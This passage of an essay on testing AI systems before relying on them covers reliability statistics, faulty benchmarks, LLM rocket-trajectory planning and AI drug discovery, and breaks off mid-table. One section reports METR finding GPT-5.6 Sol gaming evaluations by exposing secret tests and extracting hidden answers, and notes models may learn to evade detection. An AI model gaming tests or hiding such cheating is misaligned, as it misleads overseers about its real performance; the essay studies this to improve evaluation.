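More cautious assumptions also require more tests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many uses a tester must observe to claim a 99% chance that the next 46 will go well. A prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely requires 4,602 uses without a failure, or 9,229 if one of them fails. When they kept only a rough outline of that prior and assumed the worst about the rest, the numbers rose to 46,861 and 52,320. For some outlines, a single failure makes the claim impossible to support, however many successes follow. The method is therefore more useful for identifying weak claims than for reducing the testing that strong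 claims need.

### Proving a part, and testing the check

Engineers can also reduce what the tests must cover by proving part of the system correct. But Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false, which makes it hard to say how much testing a proof can replace.

Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system for it. A language model does not meet this condition, because training sets the billions of numbers inside it. A check on the model's output is a better candidate, since it can be a short conventional program. Engineers could prove, for instance, that the check rejects every trajectory that enters a forbidden zone under the stated equations. The tests would then have to show that the equations and the zone are the ones the operator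 meant.

Concentrating on the check can also save a great deal of testing. Take a budget of 5 undetected errors per million calculations. Testing the model and its check together would require 600,000 calculations without an undetected error. The tester could instead show separately that the model errs at most 1% of the time, which takes at least 300 problems, and that the check misses at most 1 error in 2,000, which takes 6,000 wrong results. (If each claim has 95% confidence, the confidence that both are true may be only 90%.)

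That saving depends on planting errors. A model with an error rate of 1% would need about 600,000 runs to make 6,000 errors on its own, which is as many runs as the direct test. Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, so a sensible compromise is to collect a few hundred real errors as well. If the check catches 300 out of 300, its miss rate on real errors is at most about 1%. The tester can also see whether the planted errors resemble the real ones.

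The records must count a check's misses and false alarms separately. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can overrule a self-driving car. In the paper's illustration, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two misses and two false alarms. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not show this difference, and the paper finds that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

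A large number of decisions can also make a monitor look more reliable than it is. For example, a monitor might miss two hazards in 50,000 decisions. If only 100 of those decisions involved a real hazard, it missed 2% of the hazards, and the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is about 6%. Evaluating a check on a language model likewise requires a record of how many results were actually wrong.

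### Faults in the test

All these numbers hold only if the test measures how the model will perform in use. It may not if the model saw the problems and their solutions during training, so a perfect score on 3,000 published exercises puts no upper limit on the error rate for new ones.

Tests can also be easier than the work. Suppose a model never fails on routine requests but gets 5% of the difficult ones wrong. If 1% of the test problems are difficult, a test of 3,000 includes 30 of them, and the model has a 21% chance of a perfect score. If 10% of the requests in service are difficult, the model will get 0.5% of all requests wrong, five times the 0.1% limit that the test seemed to establish. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a reliability figure applies to a product only in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it for another. The test problems therefore have to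 match the requests the model will get in service.

Answer keys also contain errors. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software faults for models to repair, with automatic tests that judge each repair. The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

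A key that rejects correct answers makes a model look worse than it is, and testers who know the key is faulty will be tempted to blame it for real failures. If they recheck only the failures, their corrections can only raise the score, because they never look at wrong answers that passed. A key that accepts half of all wrong answers doubles the upper limit on the error rate, so a perfect score on 3,000 problems supports a limit of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. If the key and the model make the same mistake, no number of tests will reveal it. Testers should therefore have someone solve a random sample of the passed problems again.

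### Models that exploit the scoring

A model can also pass a test by cheating. METR (2026) found this when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's software tasks. It counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up.

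The estimate of the 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats those runs.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest of these values is roughly the same as the older Claude Opus 4.6's, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

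METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the runs leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data at all, which explains the enormous interval. Counting them as successes gives a value far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure. The lowest value depends on METR having found the cheating, and the wording of the tasks and prompts may affect how often a model cheats. From other test scores and the general trend, METR judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors. (OpenAI had to approve the text before publication, although METR says that this did not change its conclusions.)

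Counting cheating as failure is the right rule for someone deciding whether to delegate, because a user who wanted working software did not get it. Runs that exploited the scoring without anyone noticing are more worrying, because each is an undetected error in the sense used here, and METR cannot tell how many there were. A lower rate of detected cheating in a later model would not show that it cheats less, since METR points out that a model may have learned to avoid detection.

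### What a sufficient test looks like

Suppose an organisation wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.1% of a model's results on one kind of request are wrong and get past its checks. A test must meet five conditions to support this claim.

1. The problems are new and sealed. People outside the model's development team write them, and keep the answers and the scoring program on a machine that the model cannot reach. Each problem serves for one test only, because the model's provider may keep a copy. For trajectories, a program can generate fresh problems on the day.

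2. The inputs are realistic. The tester draws them from the requests that the organisation actually receives, with their original wording and gaps, and in the same proportions of routine and difficult cases. The sample size is the number of different problems, after a correction for any that share a template.

3. The test includes planted traps. Some requests leave out a necessary value, mix units, use "height" ambiguously or ask for a trajectory that no engine could fly, so the right response is a question or a refusal. Another trap is a fake answer file within the model's reach, with an alarm that sounds if the model opens it. The tester scores the traps separately, since they are far more common in the test than in real work, and plants wrong results to measure the check's miss rate.

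4. The tester writes down the pass mark beforehand, including what happens after an error. A test of 3,000 problems with no errors allowed is harsh: a model with a true rate of 0.02%, well within the claim, would fail it 45% of the time. If the tester plans for 6,300 problems and allows two errors, the same model fails only 13% of the time. Starting with 3,000 problems and extending the test after each of the first two errors is not equivalent. It raises the chance of passing a model whose true rate is exactly 0.1% from 5% to about 9%.

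5. The model version stays fixed, along with its instructions, its tools and the check. If the tester rewrites the instructions to cure an error that the test exposed, the rewrite may cause new errors elsewhere. Salako and Muhammad recommend, following earlier work on software testing, that the tester keep counting the old error and assume that the repair changed nothing. With a language model, even that may be too generous, so the changed system should face a full set of new problems. The same applies when the provider replaces the model, and monitoring in service has to catch the replacements that nobody announces.

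## Rocket trajectories: what models have done and what would justify relying on them

In February 2023, ChatGPT failed a simple test of rocketry. *We asked the new AI to do some simple rocket science* (Brumfiel, 2023) reports that ChatGPT gave the American broadcaster NPR several versions of the rocket equation. A rocket scientist who reviewed its work said the equation would not work because it left out too many variables. ChatGPT also got wrong the thrust-to-weight ratio, which shows whether a rocket can lift off.

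That failure no longer reflects what models can do, because the models of 2026 derive much harder equations. But NPR tested only one of four roles a model can play in planning a flight.

| Role | What the model produces | What turns it into a flight path |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the answer | The burns themselves | Nothing further |
| Writing the code | A program | The program, when someone runs it |
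| Formulating the problem | Constraints in mathematical form | An existing optimiser |
| Commanding the vehicle | Instructions for the vehicle | The vehicle, when it carries them out |

The model's role determines what an operator can check. If the model states a burn itself, the operator can check only one answer at a time. If it writes a program, the operator can run thousands of test cases before anyone relies on it. When the model hands the calculation to an existing optimiser, most of the remaining errors are misread requests. If it commands the vehicle directly, any check has to come before the vehicle acts.

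### Stating the answer

In *AstroMind*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models noisy observations of a spacecraft and asked for quantities describing its manoeuvre, such as the delta-v. They tested openly available models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because larger ones would not fit on a satellite's computer.

Median errors varied widely between models. Google's Gemma-3 with 27 billion parameters had a median error of 85%, while Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion had one of 0.46%. However, Qwen3's median covers only the 111 of 241 questions for which the scoring software could compare a number. Another model, QwQ, had a median error of zero, but on only 60 answers. Liu and colleagues suspect that it often repeated values from the scenario text.

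The median error of a small version of Qwen3 fell from 5.0% to 1.6% when it was prompted to make a plan, check units at every step and check at the end whether the result was physically plausible. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, so their error rates are weak evidence of what the best models can do.

### Recomputing a transfer to geostationary orbit

Moving a satellite from low orbit to geostationary orbit is a common manoeuvre that shows what recomputation can achieve. In this example, the satellite starts in a circular orbit 400 kilometres above the Earth, or 6,778 kilometres from its centre. Geostationary orbit is 42,164 kilometres from the centre, where the satellite goes round once a day and stays above one spot on the equator.

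The usual route is half an ellipse that touches both circles. The satellite speeds up to enter the ellipse, coasts to the highest point and speeds up again to stay there. Its speed v at distance r follows from

v² = μ × (2 / r − 1 / a)

Here μ measures the Earth's gravity, as before, and a is half the length of the ellipse, in this case 24,471 kilometres. For a circle, a equals r.

| Place | Speed before the burn (km/s) | Speed after the burn (km/s) | Burn (km/s) |
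|---|---|---|---|
| Low orbit | 7.67 | 10.07 | 2.40 |
| Highest point | 1.62 | 3.07 | 1.46 |

Suppose a model makes the first burn 1% too small, an error of 24 metres per second. With the lower speed, the equation gives an ellipse whose highest point is 40,757 kilometres from the Earth's centre, about 1,400 kilometres too low. Each metre per second moves the highest point by about 60 kilometres, so an error of 0.46%, Qwen3's median, would put it about 660 kilometres too low. A validated program would detect either error in a fraction of a second.

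An engine that delivers 1% too little thrust would cause the same shortfall. No check of the plan can prevent that, so the operator has to track the satellite after the burn. The coast to the highest point takes 5.3 hours, which leaves time to measure the actual orbit and adjust the next burn.

Recomputation can't expose a wrong target orbit, just as it couldn't expose the misread height earlier. A rocket launched due east from Cape Canaveral reaches an orbit tilted 28.5 degrees to the equator. Suppose the model ignores the tilt and plans the transfer in the tilted plane. Its two burns are the ones in the table, and recomputing them always gives the same values. The satellite reaches the right distance and circles once a day, but it swings 28.5 degrees north and south of the equator, so a fixed dish on the ground would lose it.

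To remove the tilt, the second burn has to turn the orbit as well as speed the satellite up:

√(1.62² + 3.07² − 2 × 1.62 × 3.07 × cos 28.5°) = 1.82 km/s

The model's answer is therefore 0.37 kilometres per second too low. With the engine from the earlier textbook exercise, the satellite would need to weigh about 12% more before the burn to carry the extra propellant.

A different kind of check, a requirement test, would find this error. It starts from the operator's words, "stays above one spot on the equator", and calculates the satellite's latitude and longitude for a day after the last burn. The latitude should stay at zero. Whoever writes the test must work from the original request, because the tilted orbit will pass a test whose target comes from the model's plan.

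### Writing the code

The Global Trajectory Optimisation Competition gives specialist teams about four weeks to solve an almost impossible problem. In the 2023 edition, GTOC 12, they had to plan a fleet of mining ships that would visit some of 60,000 asteroids and bring as much material as possible back to Earth within 15 years. Del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, gave the same problem to an agent that writes, runs and revises programs. The competition's official validator accepted none of the agent's results.

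The group examined the 20 best drafts by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, letting the model repair each one up to 20 times. The most serious and widespread errors involved units and reference frames. The model mixed kilometres with metres and days with seconds, or used a software library without converting its units. In one typical case, it passed a distance in astronomical units to a routine that required kilometres. When the routine found no route, the model searched a wider range of launch dates instead of checking the numbers.

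Some failures were unrelated to physics. An empty line at the end of the solution file crashed the validator, and the model often kept adding one even after repeated error messages. It also tended to change several things at once, so a fix could introduce new faults.

The models did better at describing a strategy. Nine models each wrote 100 plans, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked them against 26 yes-or-no criteria written by expert competitors. Average scores ranged from 5.46 for OpenAI's o1 to 21.15 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Del Campo and colleagues conclude that models fail mainly at implementation. The errors they found fit that conclusion, but their close study of repairs covered only Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it doesn't show how well Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have implemented its own plans.

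The scores also depend heavily on the judge. When four models marked the same ten drafts by GPT-5, their average scores were 10.75, 13.06, 15.88 and 19.75. The group considers the relative scores stable, but two of the judges ranked o3's drafts highest and the other two preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A high mark from a language model is therefore weak evidence that a plan would work, and the validator's result is much stronger evidence. Newer models have since replaced all the models in this study.

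*HELIOS* (Huang, 2026) gave the model a narrower task. An electric engine may push gently for months. Optimal control theory supplies extra equations that the route using the least fuel must satisfy. A solver guesses the unknown starting values in these equations, calculates the flight, measures how far it misses the required conditions, and adjusts the guess. The model derives the equations and writes the mission-specific parts of the program, while fixed code handles the rest.

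Huang tried eight openly available models on 11 problems. The best, Qwen3.7-Max, produced a program that converged on a solution for six. Across all eight models, 24 of 88 attempts converged. Huang ran the models with extended reasoning switched off, so they might do better with it on. The solver also started from random guesses, so it could fail even when the equations were right.

The overall scores look better than this because Huang awarded up to 70 of the 100 points on each problem for parsing the request, deriving the equations and producing a program that compiles, even if the program never finds a trajectory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest total, 905 out of 1,100, but found only four solutions. The number of solutions is therefore a better guide for an operator than the total score.

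HELIOS includes a check that uses algebra software to rederive some of the equations and compare them with the model's. The check was wrong in 25% of cases, partly because it failed to recognise that two correct forms of an expression were equal. Huang responded by making it advisory, so the system now writes the program even when the check fails. False alarms no longer stop correct work, but a real error in the derivation can now get through even if the check catches it. The 25% figure combines false alarms and misses, so it doesn't show how much protection was lost.

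A later check can catch some of those errors. In one successful case, the program planned a tour of five asteroids during which the spacecraft's mass fell from 2,000 to 1,522.46 kilograms. Huang reports a delta-v of 8,026 metres per second, and the rocket equation gives the same figure for those masses and the engine's specific impulse of 3,000 seconds. Replaying the flight would also show whether the spacecraft arrives. But an error in the extra equations could produce a route that gets the spacecraft there but wastes fuel, which only a comparison with another solution would reveal.

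A much stronger result came from *ScienceFlow* (2026), a system from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab that can work on a problem for days. It entered the European Space Agency's fourth Space Optimisation Competition, in which a spacecraft orbiting the Moon has to visit a set of targets as quickly as possible. Entrants choose the order of the visits, the departure times and the length of each transfer. An official evaluator tests every entry against the rules and calculates how long the route takes.

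| Track | ScienceFlow's duration (days) | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 116.911 | 10th |
| Medium | 234.929 | 8th |
| Hard | 393.229 | 3rd |

The system spent ten days on the hard track. One of its agents began with a mission of 1,928 days and spent a long time refining the timing of poor routes. Its biggest gain came after it started choosing each target by its position along the orbit, which cut the mission from 1,641 days to 573. Only 26 of the 185 valid solutions it submitted improved on the best so far.

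Nobody had to trust the model for this result, because the evaluator confirmed that the route obeyed the rules. The evaluator could not confirm that the route was the fastest. The winning team's mission took 337.646 days, and ScienceFlow's took 16% longer. The evaluator also simplifies the physics by calculating each transfer under the gravity of a single body. Before a real flight, engineers would have to simulate the route with the Moon's uneven gravity and Earth's pull.

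Better models may not explain the difference from GTOC 12. ScienceFlow used newer models, but it also had ten days, while the earlier agent's instructions allowed ten hours, and it faced a different problem. The two results show that an official validator makes a model's failures harmless, since both systems produced many bad attempts and nobody could mistake one for a solution.

### Formulating the problem for a solver

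In this role, the model writes the constraints, and an optimiser that engineers already trust does the calculation. How well this works depends greatly on what information the model is given about the existing program. In *Semantic Constraint Synthesis for Adaptive Trajectory Optimization via Large Language Models*, Brosius, Takubo and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to add constraints to a program that plans one spacecraft's path around another. They ran three requests 100 times each. Given only the program and the request, the model succeeded in 5% of runs on one request and never on the other two. When it was also given a written description of the variables and equations, it succeeded in 95 to 98% of runs.

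Splitting the work between two models could lose information. The researchers had one model write the constraint as mathematics and another turn it into code. When the second model did not also receive the original description, success on one request fell from 96% to 51%. All these percentages come from just three requests, so they are weak evidence of how well the models would handle new ones.

The reference answers show how easily people miss this kind of error. One request limits the total delta-v in the first half of the flight to 2 millimetres per second, but the sample code applies that limit to each burn. With 100 possible burns in that half, the total could reach 200 millimetres per second. If the researchers judged the trajectories by the per-burn limit, they could have passed one that violated the request.

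The group tested its later tool, PLUTO, more broadly, on 50 different requests run with Claude Sonnet 5. Brosius and colleagues first solved each request by hand, then recorded how far each run got. The 94% success rate mentioned earlier comes from this test.

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| The solver returned a trajectory | 50 of 50 |
| The trajectory met the request | 47 of 50 |
| The constraints matched the researchers' own | 45 of 50 |
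| The solver converged normally | 42 of 50 |

Constraints that differed from the researchers' were not always wrong. PLUTO interpreted a "corridor" as a cylinder when they had meant flat walls, but the trajectory still satisfied the request. The real failures came from making the problem too complicated. Two requests required the spacecraft to stay on either side of a forbidden zone. An engineer would pick one side, which gives the solver an easy problem. PLUTO tried to allow both sides, and the solver could not handle the resulting problem. In one of those runs, PLUTO had found the simple version but discarded it. In the remaining failure, it started with a correct constraint, ran into difficulty and added complications until the constraint was wrong.

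All three failures occurred in runs where the solver had not converged normally, so an operator could reject every such run. In this test, that rule would have caught all three wrong trajectories and rejected 5 of the 47 good ones. The rule is sensible and easy to apply, but with only three errors to catch, its true miss rate could be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. It would also not catch a misread request, such as one with the wrong target orbit, if the resulting problem were easy for the solver.

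The test was also limited to requests for which the researchers had already found a solution. An operator needs to know what the tool does with an order that no spacecraft could carry out, and whether it responds to an ambiguous order with a clarifying question.

### Commanding the vehicle

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres across Mars along routes that Anthropic's Claude models had planned. Human planners normally study the terrain and set waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover takes up new instructions. For these drives, JPL gave the models images taken from orbit and data on the slope of the ground. The models identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples and laid out a continuous path with waypoints.

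Claude did not steer the rover, whose own software compared possible paths as it drove. Engineers ran the commands through the software replica described earlier before sending them. JPL's announcement does not mention whether people also reviewed the waypoints, or how many plans the engineers rejected. A rover can usually stop at an obstacle and wait for instructions, but a spacecraft that misses the moment for a burn may not get another chance.

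The drives show that a model's plan can pass through a real mission's checks and work on another planet. They tell us almost nothing about how often such plans fail, because two successes in two drives rule out only failure rates above 78%, at 95% confidence.

### What NASA and the launch rules require

NASA issued its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in 2008 in response to the inquiry into the 2003 loss of the Space Shuttle Columbia. During that flight, engineers used a model to estimate the damage from a piece of foam, but the model's test data came from debris hundreds of times smaller.

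The standard requires the people who use a simulation to grade its credibility from 0 to 4 on each of eight factors. These include verification, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which means comparing its results with measurements of the real system. Other factors cover the origin of the input data, the uncertainty of the results and how much the results change when the inputs vary. The decision-maker receives the grades along with the result and a statement of its uncertainty. A project should demand more evidence when a decision depends more on the simulation and when an error would have worse consequences.

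A simulation needs this evidence whether a person or a language model wrote it. A model's high score on a mathematics benchmark does not show whether a program it wrote agrees with the flight of a real rocket. The input data factor is especially relevant because the Mars Climate Orbiter's data file would have deserved a low grade on it.

Part 450 of the US regulations requires operators of commercial launches and re-entries to show by analysis that a flight stays within the limits on public risk. Under section 450.101(g), the analysis must use accurate data and be statistically valid. Its results must also agree with benchmarks such as tests, earlier accidents or more detailed methods, or be more cautious. Section 450.115 requires the operator to describe the method, justify its assumptions and explain how closely the benchmarks resemble the planned flight.

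This analysis needs more than one correct trajectory. Section 450.117 requires one set of trajectories to cover conditions known before launch, such as the planned launch time, and another to cover random differences, such as slightly more or less thrust. Section 450.119 adds the paths the rocket might take after a malfunction.

Section 450.141 sets further rules for software and data that could endanger the public. The operator must grade each item by how critical it is, link every safety requirement to evidence that the item meets it, and control versions. Nobody may approve their own work. The rules also cover other companies' products, so an operator could not simply rely on an AI provider's assurances.

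A model that writes a new program for every launch would fit these rules badly, because the operator would have no fixed method to describe and compare with benchmarks. The fit is much better if the model writes the program once and the operator then tests and freezes it. The analysis for an orbital launch covers the flight only up to orbital insertion. It doesn't cover a satellite's later climb to geostationary orbit on its own engine, so the operator, the customer and the insurer have to agree on what evidence is enough for that climb.

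### The evidence that each role needs

When a model states an answer, the evidence for relying on it has to come from checking that answer. But if validated software recomputes every burn, the operator may as well use the software's numbers. Asking a model is worthwhile only when finding a good answer is much harder than checking it, such as when choosing a route among thousands of asteroids. The operator then needs to check every answer with a program that has accurately reproduced real flights, and test it against requirements taken directly from the original request. With both checks in place, the model's error rate mainly affects how many answers the operator has to discard.

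Testing can better justify relying on code that a model writes, because a finished program stays the same. The operator can test the program on 3,000 generated transfers, and if it passes them all, the result supports an upper limit of 0.1% on its failure rate for such transfers. The test cases should include inputs in different units and reference frames, because these often went wrong in GTOC 12. The operator has to repeat the whole test each time the model rewrites the program.

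The operator of a system like ScienceFlow should also test the final route with a second, more detailed simulation that the search has never had access to. The system tries solution after solution against the same evaluator, and a long search may well exploit any gap in that evaluator, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with METR's software tests. A search for the highest score will also tend to use up whatever error the evaluator allows, which is a milder form of the same problem. The GTOC 12 validator, for example, accepts errors of up to 1,000 kilometres in position and 1 metre per second in velocity.

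Formulation is the hardest of the three planning roles to justify, because the optimiser will correctly solve whatever problem it is given, even the wrong one. PLUTO's three failures in 50 requests are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 15%. At that rate, an operator who accepts one undetected error in 1,000 plans needs a check that misses no more than about 1 wrong formulation in 150. To show that with 95% confidence, the operator would have to test the check on about 450 wrong formulations and have it catch them all, but PLUTO's test produced only three.

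Collecting 450 examples is feasible. Engineers could alter correct formulations of real requests to reproduce mistakes that models make, such as limiting each burn when the request limits the total, or leaving out a tilt. A person or a second model would then write a requirement test for each request without seeing the formulation. Until such a study exists, a specialist should compare every formulation with the request before anyone uses the plan, though the optimiser still saves the specialist much of the work.

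Relying on a model's commands requires all the evidence needed to rely on the plan behind them, plus a safeguard against commands that are still wrong. A short conventional program can reject any burn that is too long, points in the wrong direction or would take the spacecraft into a forbidden zone. This works no matter how the model arrived at the command. Engineers have to base the limits on the mission's requirements and test them against commands that should pass, because blocking a necessary burn can also cause the loss of the spacecraft.

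While people can still inspect a command before sending it, the model's record matters less than the quality of that inspection. The next step is to send routine, reversible commands after automatic checks alone, while still requiring a specialist's approval for irreversible burns. Rover drives are good candidates because a rover can stop, and each drive adds to the record. If the automatic checks accepted no unsafe plans in 300 drives, we could be about 95% confident that the rate of unsafe drives was at most 1% on similar terrain. Plans that engineers corrected before sending would have to count as failures.

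## Finding drug candidates: claims that only an experiment can settle

Validated software can show within seconds that a rocket trajectory is bad, but chemists have no such software for checking a drug that a model proposes. Laboratory tests can show within days or weeks whether a molecule acts on cells, but learning whether it helps patients takes years of trials. A model can still be useful if most of its proposals are wrong, as long as its users know how often it is wrong and can afford the tests.

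### What a language model does in discovery

Much of the work is reading. Zhang and colleagues describe SPIRES, a method in which an LLM extracts structured data from the text of scientific papers. The LLM can invent facts at this stage. *Why scientific AI needs clear lines of sight* (Buntz, 2024) cites a study that found hallucination rates of 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.3% for Google's Bard. Both models are obsolete, but the remedy that Buntz describes, retrieval-augmented generation, is still in use. Software searches a database for relevant documents and adds them to the request, so that the model can cite them. A reader can then look up the source, though a genuine paper may also be wrong.

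From this reading, the model can propose a target, for example by connecting a report that a protein is overactive in diseased tissue with a report of how to block it. It can then suggest molecules, either new structures or existing drugs for a new use (repurposing). LLMs also plan experiments. CRISPR-GPT designs gene-editing experiments, and Zhang and colleagues describe a system in which an LLM planned and carried out chemical syntheses. Once there are results, a model can write code to analyse them and can explain what they mean.

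Some of the best-known successes of AI in biology came from specialised models instead. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts protein shapes. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes AlphaFold's strength to narrow, specialised data that scientists had collected over decades. ChemBERT reads molecules written as strings of characters, such as CCO for ethanol. Evo learned from millions of genomes of microbes and the viruses that infect them. It designed gene-editing complexes, and researchers confirmed in the laboratory that some of them worked.

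Several of these models have the same internal architecture as an LLM but were trained on molecules or DNA instead of prose, so they cannot read a paper or discuss a disease. An LLM can use one as a tool, just as the chemistry system ChemCrow uses chemical analysis software. When a company announces an "AI-discovered" drug, it helps to know which model did which part of the work, because the error rate of one kind of model does not apply to the other.

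### Why most leads are false

Active molecules are rare, so even a good model produces mostly false leads. Suppose a library of 10,000 candidates contains 50 active molecules, and a model finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The chemist gets 40 true leads and about 498 false ones, so only about 7% of the leads are real. The model also rejects 10 active molecules, which nobody can identify without testing the rejected candidates.

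The model is still useful. The chemist tests 538 molecules instead of 10,000 and finds 40 of the 50 active ones, whereas 538 molecules picked at random would include only two or three. But a company that described the model as "95% accurate" would mislead its customers, although the figure is correct. The model classifies 94.9% of the library correctly, while a program that called every molecule inactive would score 99.5%.

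The general formula for the share of leads that are real is

share real = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate (the share of candidates that are active), s is the share of active candidates that the model finds, and f is the share of inactive candidates that it wrongly flags. The table shows what happens when the model improves, or when a second model with the same error rates must also approve each lead.

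| Version | True leads | False leads | Share of leads that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40 | 498 | 7% |
| Model finds every active molecule | 50 | 498 | 9% |
| Model wrongly flags 0.5% instead of 5% | 40 | 50 | 45% |
| Second model with independent errors | 32 | 25 | 56% |
| Second model that repeats half of the false flags | 32 | 249 | 11% |

Finding more of the active molecules barely improves the quality of the list, because the false leads come from the 9,950 inactive molecules. Adding a second model helps greatly only if its errors are independent of the first model's, and it also raises the number of active molecules lost from 10 to 18.

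### The argument that experiments will filter out the errors

Some people would accept these odds and delegate discovery to models on weak evidence. They argue that a wrong lead must pass laboratory tests, animal studies, three phases of trials and a regulator before it reaches a patient. The laboratory tests are cheap and effective. If a test passes 95% of active molecules and 1% of inactive ones, it reduces the 538 leads to 38 true and 5 false, and the model's poor record hardly matters.

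Comparing the model with people strengthens the argument further. On Chancellor's figures, only 6.7% of the programmes that enter Phase 1 end in approval, so most of what human experts propose also fails, yet nobody demands that chemists prove a low error rate before they suggest a molecule. A laboratory that ignored a model until somebody proved it reliable would also miss any good ideas the model produced in the meantime. ScienceFlow's search for a lunar route similarly depended on a filter.

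I would not quarrel with this for a laboratory test that costs little and harms nobody.

 The argument weakens at later stages, where the tests are slow, expensive and performed on people, and some errors pass through every stage.

### What the filter misses

If the model rejects a good candidate, later tests will not recover it. In the example, the model rejects about 9,460 molecules, 10 of which are active, so a chemist testing the rejects at random would need about 950 tests on average to find an active one. It takes less work to add known active molecules to the candidates and count how many the model rejects, provided its training data doesn't mention them.

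The trials can also miss rare harms. Even if 1,500 people take the drug, there is a 22% chance that a side effect that occurs in one patient in a thousand never appears, and a single case may look like a coincidence.

Filtering out weak candidates puts people at risk, because part of the filtering happens in human trials. If the three phases enroll 50, 300 and 1,500 participants, which is within the FDA's ranges, developers need about 5,800 participants for each approved drug at Chancellor's success rates. If weaker candidates halved the Phase 2 success rate, from 28% to 14%, that number would rise to about 8,700. The additional volunteers would take risks for drugs that don't work, and the test that exposes an error can itself injure them, as happened in the TGN1412 trial.

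Finally, the filter fails if the model that made the claim also judges the data. Researchers commonly call a result positive if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. An analyst who looks at ten unrelated outcomes and reports the best one has a 40% chance of getting a positive result for a useless drug. In the example, a properly analyzed test that passes 5% of inactive molecules and 80% of active ones would leave 32 true leads and 25 false ones. If reporting the best of ten outcomes raises the pass rate for inactive molecules to 40%, about 199 false leads remain, and the share of real leads drops from 56% to 14%. People make this mistake too, but a model can try hundreds of analyses in an afternoon.

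### Proposals that worked in cells

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of agents built on Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose LLM. The agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. In *Towards an AI co-scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) asked the system for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists chose five of its suggestions for testing, and three inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

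Three successes in five are compatible with a true success rate from 15% to 95%. Specialists picked the five, so the result reflects their judgement as well as the model's. Many substances harm cancer cells in a dish without being useful medicines. One of the three successes, the cholesterol drug cerivastatin, left the market in 2001 after patients died of muscle damage.

A second test included a comparison with an expert. *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) tested drugs against scarring in small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue. Two of the three kinds of drug that the co-scientist had proposed worked, while neither of the two that a researcher had picked did. This is the right kind of test, but it is tiny. If two of the five kinds work, a model picking three at random would include both 30% of the time.

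In a third case, the co-scientist's top hypothesis about how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria matched a result that researchers at Imperial College London had not yet published. The system had access to a 2023 paper by the same group that contained an important part of the answer. It still had to draw the right conclusion, but it had less to work out than the headlines suggested.

*Robin: A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse that covers more of the process. It also runs on general-purpose LLMs. Robin looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. People tested its first suggestions on cultured cells. Robin then analysed the data and proposed a follow-up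 experiment, and a second round led to ripasudil, an eye drug that Japan had already approved for glaucoma.

Ripasudil made the cultured cells take up more debris, but nobody had shown that this preserves a patient's sight. Robin also analysed its own experiments, which makes them a weaker check on its claims. The result would be more convincing if a separate group had analysed the data without knowing which drug was which. Robin and the co-scientist have each shown that an LLM can make a proposal worth testing, but neither has a long enough record to estimate how often that happens.

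### Results from patients

LLMs played little part in the most advanced of these cases. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. The company Insilico Medicine used specialised software to pick the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, from biological data and publications. It used specialised generative models to design the molecule.

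Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report the Phase 2a trial in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who received what. The trial mainly tested safety. In the three drug groups, 72% to 83% of patients had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

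The result that attracted attention was lung capacity, measured as the volume of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath.

| Group | Patients | Mean change in lung capacity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
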